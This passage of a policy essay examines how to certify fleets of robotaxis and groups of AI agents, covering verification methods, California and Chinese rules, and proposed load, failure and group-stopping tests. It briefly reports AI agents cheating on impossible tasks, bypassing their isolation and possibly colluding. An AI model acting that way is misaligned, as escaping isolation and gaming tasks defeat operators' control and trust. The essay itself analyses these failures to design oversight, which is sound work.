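The methods cover different routes, so a certifier who relied on only one would miss important failures.

| Method | Amplification | Deadlock | Overload | Partial failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions and contracts | Yes, for any length | Only if someone has a duty to move | Yes, if contracts limit bursts | Only if contracts cover faulty machines |
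| Model checking for any size | Poorly, if the model omits physical motion | Yes, if the model includes blocking | Yes, if the model includes the shared service | Yes, up to a given share of faulty agents |
| Hazard analysis | Identifies the risk without measuring it | The same | The same | The same |
| Tests at increasing scale | Yes, up to the size tested | Only in arrangements that occur | Yes, if requests come in bursts | Yes, for the faults introduced |

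Hazard analysis is most useful at the start because it shows which contracts, models and tests are needed. AERoS has a place to record all of them.

Contracts work best for machines from different makers, because an examiner can check each guarantee separately. Parameterised model checking usually assumes identical agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's framework can accommodate several types, but each maker would have to supply its own model. Hazard analysis covers several makers only if its diagram includes them. Pimentel and Guska's diagram has one fleet operator and treats all other vehicles as uncontrollable, which would include a rival's robotaxis.

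Contracts also make updates easier to verify. Sharf and colleagues point out that only the changed part needs checking again if its contract stays the same. A model checker has to run again on the new design, which may take seconds or may no longer be feasible. Results from large-scale tests take the most work to renew, because even a small change to every car's software could alter how a thousand cars interact. The operator could repeat the tests at the sizes and stresses that came closest to failure, although the update may have moved the weak point.

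Agents that keep learning are the hardest to verify. A proof about a trained network applies only until the network changes, and AERoS does not cover robots that learn individually. A guarantee can still hold as an agent learns if something outside the agent enforces it. For example, a server can limit an AI agent to ten requests a minute, whatever the agent has learned. Such a limit would not stop agents from colluding through public price lists.

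## What present rules certify, and proposals to certify populations

Regulators seldom require any of these methods. Present rules mostly apply to one vehicle design or one company at a time, and only a few provisions cover the collective behavior of many approved machines.

### Cars with adaptive cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven production cars that were legally on sale in 2018. All seven amplified speed changes, so the rules at the time did not keep string-unstable cars off the road. ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, includes tests of whether a single car can detect a vehicle ahead, pick the right one to follow and keep following it through a bend, but a car can pass these tests and still brake harder than the car in front of it.

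Smith and Wansley write in *Regulating Robotaxis* that US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, while European authorities check vehicles before they go on sale. A two-car test of amplification would fit either system because it applies to one car model at a time.

The US road safety regulator can also investigate vehicles and seek recalls of defective ones. It has relied on these powers instead of writing safety standards for automated driving. A recall works well for a fault in every car's software, but it is an awkward remedy for an overload, which depends on the size of the fleet and the number of staff and may occur even if no car is defective.

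### California's vehicle rules

With little federal regulation, the states decide what the operator of a driverless fleet has to prove. According to Smith and Wansley, Arizona mainly requires a company to acknowledge in writing that its vehicles comply with the law and to give the police a plan for dealing with them. California requires much more. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. That was four months after the San Francisco blackout, but the DMV had issued the first draft in 2024.

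California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to complete 50,000 test miles on public roads before it can deploy driverless cars of ordinary size and speed. Five cars driving 10,000 miles each could meet this requirement, even if the manufacturer then deployed a thousand cars.

The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the safety case as an argument about "an automated driving system", and the description "may include" the expected fleet size. The department says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it lets manufacturers explain which standards and methods they used because no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. A company could include a hazard analysis of its whole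 fleet, but it is not required to.

The rules on remote assistance have a similar gap. A manufacturer must describe how it decides how many assistants should be available at a given time, but the rules set no minimum and require no test under load. It must also state the average and maximum delay in the data link between car and assistant. These figures do not include the wait for a free assistant, which was the delay that mattered in San Francisco.

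Once a company has a deployment permit, it needs new approval before it

- drives on another type of road or in another area
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- operates on other days or at other hours
- adds another vehicle model
- drops a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- moves to a different level of automation

This list doesn't include fleet growth or software updates. A company therefore needs approval to run its cars until 2 am instead of midnight, but not to expand its fleet from 100 cars to 1,000. Deployment permits also never expire, whereas companies have to renew testing permits every two years.

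California's DMV can now order a company to run fewer self-driving cars in an area until it has fixed a problem. Earlier rules allowed the department only to suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars caused repeated disruption in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the company's fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California treats fleet size as a risk only after something has gone wrong.

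Two provisions do apply to a whole fleet in an emergency. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to certify that staff who know a car's situation answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one such call lasted 53 minutes. Within two minutes of a message from emergency officials, a company must also order its fleet to leave or avoid an area, but the rules do not limit how long the cars then take to leave. The manufacturer certifies these abilities itself, and the rules do not require a drill with hundreds of cars.

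### Two ways to count stopped cars

The state's Public Utilities Commission separately licenses paid passenger service, and Covington notes that the new vehicle rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. The commission counts two-minute stops, the measure Waymo reported for the blackout, including stops that a remote assistant can resolve. The DMV counts only what it calls vehicle immobilizations, in which a car stops in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

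In an overload, stops far outnumber immobilizations. At most about 4 percent of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would have counted as immobilizations, because the others ended without anyone retrieving the car. A car that blocked an intersection for 20 minutes and drove on after an assistant answered would not appear in the DMV's figures.

The DMV requires companies to report how long each immobilized car stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were immobilized at the same time. Knowing about simultaneous immobilizations would help the department recognise a common-cause failure like the one suspected in Wuhan. If companies also had to report whether the commission's two-minute stops were simultaneous, that would help reveal overloads.

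Neither count can reveal amplification. Companies must report hard braking only for vehicles they are testing, and only when a car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for half a second. The fourth car in the test by Milanés and colleagues braked at about 2.9 m/s², below that threshold.

### China's pause on new permits

China reacted to the Wuhan stoppage by directly limiting the number of vehicles. A few weeks later, Beijing suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide. This kept companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering more cities, according to Gioino (2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* adds that the pause led to industry-wide reviews.

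The pause covered every company, although only Baidu's cars had stopped. That was reasonable if other fleets depended on a remote connection in the same way. But no findings from Wuhan have been published, so there is no publicly known test for other companies to pass or specific weakness for them to fix. The pause allows time to write such a test, which is still needed.

### Laws on AI models

The new state laws on advanced AI apply mainly to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for their most capable models and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A company's duties under these laws depend on its size and its models, not on how many agents run at once. A company that runs a thousand agents on another firm's model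 may have no such duties, even though it decides how many agents share a service.

The EU AI Act similarly regulates AI systems, general-purpose models, and the companies that supply or use them. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing groups, because it lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can create serious risk. This gives developers a reason to test models in groups, but the code does not specify a group size or a load test.

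### Permits tied to fleet size

The simplest proposal came from Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who both told Insurance Journal after the blackout that companies should meet additional permit requirements once their fleets grow beyond a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe.

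The article does not give a size, and a single number for all companies would work badly. In the invented fleet described earlier, 20 assistants could support 400 cars in a blackout, and 50 could support 1,000. A threshold of 500 cars would come too late for a company with 20 assistants and needlessly restrict one with 50. A better threshold would depend on how many requests a company's staff can answer during a burst.

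### Permits in stages

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) had proposed a more detailed scheme three months before the blackout. Its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) has five stages. A company may advance only after driving enough miles with few enough crashes, stops and obstructions of emergency crews, and it can be moved back a stage for poor results. The table shows some of the limits, which SFCTA offers as placeholders.

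| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Unplanned stops over 2 minutes, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | none set |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | 500,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | 167,000 |
| Commercial 2 | 500 | 25,000 |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | 12,500 |

The caps would probably not have prevented the blackout jam. San Francisco has about 830,000 residents, so the last stage would allow roughly 3,300 cars and the stage before it would allow 1,650. Waymo had about 1,000 when its assistants became overloaded.

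The limit on stops would not have revealed the problem either, because it is an average over miles. At its strictest, it allows a company one long stop every 8,000 miles. All 1,593 stops in the blackout would fit within that limit if the company had driven 12.7 million miles with no others. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. A fleet that blocks a city by stopping 365 times in one evening has the same yearly average as one that stops once a day without blocking it. The scheme would need a separate limit on how many cars may be stopped at the same time.

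SFCTA tested its scheme on simulated data for an invented company. The simulation gave each car a certain chance of a stop per mile, so one car's stop could not make another's more likely. The test therefore could not show how the scheme handles a collective failure.

The same example shows how rates can mislead in a small fleet. The invented company had one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles, a rate of 324 per 100 million miles. This was far above the limit of 132, so the company went on probation. Yet a company whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have about a one in three chance of at least one such collision over that distance. SFCTA leaves the decision about penalties to the regulator, which helps in cases like this. It also says the scheme is meant to limit the public's exposure to risk, not to prove statistically that the cars are safe.

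### Emergency exercises for whole companies

Smith and Wansley want to regulate robotaxi companies and their fleets. Regulators would audit the companies' plans by requiring them to take part in simulated emergencies, such as lost communications, flooded roads, police directing traffic at hundreds of intersections, and too few free remote assistants. Such an exercise addresses the cause of the San Francisco jam more directly than a cap or an average does, if it includes the full number of cars and only the staff who would be on duty.

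They also want companies to keep enough cars available to evacuate people who no longer own one. This conflicts somewhat with the proposals to restrict large fleets, because every additional car can request help or block a road. An evacuation exercise could determine how many cars a city needs and whether the company can support them. If the company can't, adding cars would make the evacuation worse.

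### Candidate requirements for groups of AI agents

Proposals for AI agents are less specific. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues classified the risks and recommended that developers test how well models cooperate and whether groups of them collude or get around safeguards. They also recommended checking whether the test results match behavior in real use. The evidence from vehicles and robots suggests six requirements that are more concrete. The numbers in the table are examples, and an examiner would have to set them for each use.

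| Requirement | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Limited amplification | Each message leads to fewer than one further message on average |
| Stated population and mix | The operator runs at most 1,000 agents, in combinations it has tested |
| Load test | Service returns to normal within ten minutes after all agents call at once |
| Partly failed members | Work continues when 5% of agents reply but complete nothing |
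| Stopping together | All agents stop within two minutes and leave no task half done |
| Approval after updates | The new version passes the tests that the old one nearly failed |

### Limiting amplification

A limit on amplification carries over best to things that an operator can count. Suppose that every message an agent receives leads it to send r further messages on average. If r is below 1, a single message leads to an average total, including itself, of

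1 / (1 − r)

This comes to 2 messages for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. If r is above 1, traffic can keep growing until something stops it.

Repeated attempts can easily multiply requests along a chain of agents. If a request passes through three agents in a row and each tries three times before giving up, a broken service at the end receives up to 27 requests instead of one. An operator can measure this increase without understanding how the agents reason, and a server can enforce a limit even if an agent changes its behaviour.

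Errors are harder to limit because an agent doesn't amplify them all by the same factor. Ordinary mistakes may fade while planted ones spread. An examiner could still reject agents that clearly enlarge ordinary mistakes, as the cruise-control condition rules out unsuitable cars. Passing that test would be only weak evidence that planted errors will not spread.

### Stating the population and mix

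There is a strong case for stating a maximum, because staff who can support 300 robotaxis in a blackout may be unable to support 600. An operator of AI agents, however, may not know how many are running, because copies are easy to start and an agent may start others to help it. Counting agents at the services they use is therefore safer than relying on a list of those the operator meant to run.

The mix of versions is harder to control. Ten versions of an agent can form 45 pairs, and 1,013 groups of two or more versions. Nobody can test them all at realistic sizes. An examiner could test the combinations the operator plans to use and restrict the certificate to those. This is practical for a company's own agents, but not for a public marketplace where strangers' agents join and leave. There, a certificate could cover only the conditions of entry and the limits the marketplace enforces.

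### Load tests of shared services

Of the six, load tests have the most direct support, from both the San Francisco blackout and Anthropic's job-queue experiment. For software, the test also takes little compute, since a program can send as many requests as 1,000 agents would without running any agents. The program has to imitate how the agents react when they get no answer, since some designs wait and others resend the request.

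Sometimes the shared service is a group of people. Suppose that 1,000 agents each need one human approval during an eight-hour day, and that each approval takes three minutes. Seven reviewers can manage the resulting 50 hours of work. If a broken database makes all the agents ask within the same hour, the reviewers need about seven hours to clear the queue. They may also start approving requests without reading them, which would make the waiting times look acceptable. A good test would therefore include some requests that reviewers ought to refuse.

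### Tests with partly failed members

Most of the evidence for testing partial failures comes from robots. The closest equivalent of a robot with failed motors is an AI agent that still answers messages and accepts tasks but no longer completes them. Other agents keep sending it work, and a monitor that only checks whether agents respond will not detect the failure. An agent that passes on outdated information could do similar harm.

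Examiners should introduce each fault in one agent and then in several, because two faulty warehouse robots caused a breakdown that one alone did not. They should also give some agents impossible tasks, since such tasks preceded the cheating in July 2026. No list of faults can be complete, so a certificate would have to name the faults tested and the share of agents that had them, as *Swarm Performance Indicators* recommends for swarms.

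### Stopping a group safely

As the Wuhan stoppage suggests, an emergency stop that works for one machine may not work for a hundred. Halting AI agents mid-task can cause similar trouble. One agent may have locked a file that others need, and another may have charged a customer without placing the order. A safer procedure first blocks new tasks, then gives each agent a short time to finish or undo its current task and release whatever it has reserved, and finally cuts off its access.

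The stop must work even when the usual connection has failed, and it must not depend on the agents' cooperation, because the agents in July bypassed their isolation. Operators can meet both conditions by having each service independently withdraw an agent's access, for instance by letting permissions expire unless they are renewed. The test should stop the full population at a busy moment and then restart it, because a thousand agents resuming at once can cause another overload.

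### Renewed approval after updates

California takes the opposite approach to updates. Manufacturers must certify that they will update their driving systems whenever safety requires it, and an update needs no new approval. This makes sense because a review that takes months would leave a known fault on the road. The drawback is that the rules require no new test of the fleet as a whole.

One compromise would let operators install urgent fixes at once and require them to repeat the most critical group tests within days. Automated tests make this easier for AI agents than for cars. Operators often limit the risk of a bad update by giving it to part of the population first, but then old and new versions have to work together. Examiners should also test mixtures of versions, because two rules that each work alone can conflict, as they did when agents pulled over to different sides. Operators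 would need advance notice to arrange these tests when a developer updates a model that many of them use.

Companies may resist repeated approval. In its filing to the utilities commission, Waymo opposed requiring a new attestation whenever a company changes its operating area or conditions in a way that affects passenger safety plans. It argued that the attestation was originally meant to ensure that newcomers had road experience, which established companies already have. That argument is weaker for major software updates, because the company gained its experience with the old software.

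### Waymo's case against new rules

Waymo also told the commission that the blackout had not raised any safety or reliability issues that needed attention in that proceeding. Its reasons were that its cars had recognised and handled the vast majority of dark traffic lights, and that it had already identified improvements to prevent a repeat, some of which were in place. This claim covers a single proceeding on passenger service and does not reject all regulation. A rule written only for dark traffic lights might do little once the cars no longer send requests for help at them.

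But other events can also exhaust the capacity for help, and this may have happened on the Fourth of July, after the fixes. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand some proof that the fleet could handle an earthquake. Waymo may well be able to provide that proof, but without an exercise or published data, the public has to rely on Waymo's judgement, and Waymo did not foresee the first overload.

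### Cost

Full-size tests are expensive, especially when they must rule out rare failures. If running one AI agent through a trial costs $2, a trial with 1,000 agents costs $2,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one trial in 20 fails takes 59 trials without a failure, which would cost $118,000. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 such trials and cost $6 million. Certifiers can afford to rule out frequent failures this way, but for rare ones they need proofs or limits that a server enforces.

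High fixed costs also favour large companies. Smith and Wansley worry that a few firms will dominate robotaxi service, and an expensive certificate could make that more likely. Requirements that grow with the number of agents would reduce the problem. A firm with five agents and no access to critical services might need only a load limit, while an operator of thousands would pay for the full set of tests.

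### Responsibility when makers differ

A certificate needs a holder, but it is unclear who should hold one for a group of machines from different makers. The machines can block one another even when each correctly follows its own maker's rules. In that case, no company has broken a requirement, and none can fix the problem alone. Hammond and colleagues list liability for harm caused by many contributors as an open question.

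Some requirements avoid this difficulty. A limit on amplification applies to each car model or agent separately, so every maker is responsible for its own product. The operator of a shared service can be responsible for load limits and conditions of entry. Under Smith and Wansley's proposed evacuation plan, officials would decide how many cars the whole industry must have available, and regulators would then assign each company a portion based on its market share. Regulators could divide the permitted number of simultaneous requests to a shared service in the same way.

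Responsibility for deadlock between systems from different makers is harder to assign, because preventing it requires a common rule about who gives way. A regulator or standards body would have to set that rule, as governments decide which side of the road people drive on. It is unclear which body could do this for agents that meet on the open internet.

### Behaviour that nobody can foresee

A more basic objection is that nobody can list in advance everything a large group might do. No general verification method works for every design, and AI agents can write new programs or find new partners after the examination. A certificate might then do harm by giving operators and the public false confidence.

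This is a good reason to certify particular limits rather than safety in general. A server can enforce a limit of, say, ten requests a minute, whatever an agent's reason for sending more. Several of the failures were also easier to predict than the objection suggests. Anyone could have multiplied the number of robotaxis by their rate of requests in a blackout and compared the result with the number of assistants.

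Regulators can let populations grow in steps and keep the power to shrink them, as California's DMV now can. Growth in steps works only if each step includes a test of the next one, because a queue can form abruptly as a fleet grows. Regulators also need data in time to act. California's reports on immobilized cars arrive once a quarter, far too late for an overload that develops within an hour. To limit the damage while a failure is under way, a regulator would need automatic alerts and an agreed number of stopped machines at which the operator must begin to withdraw the rest.
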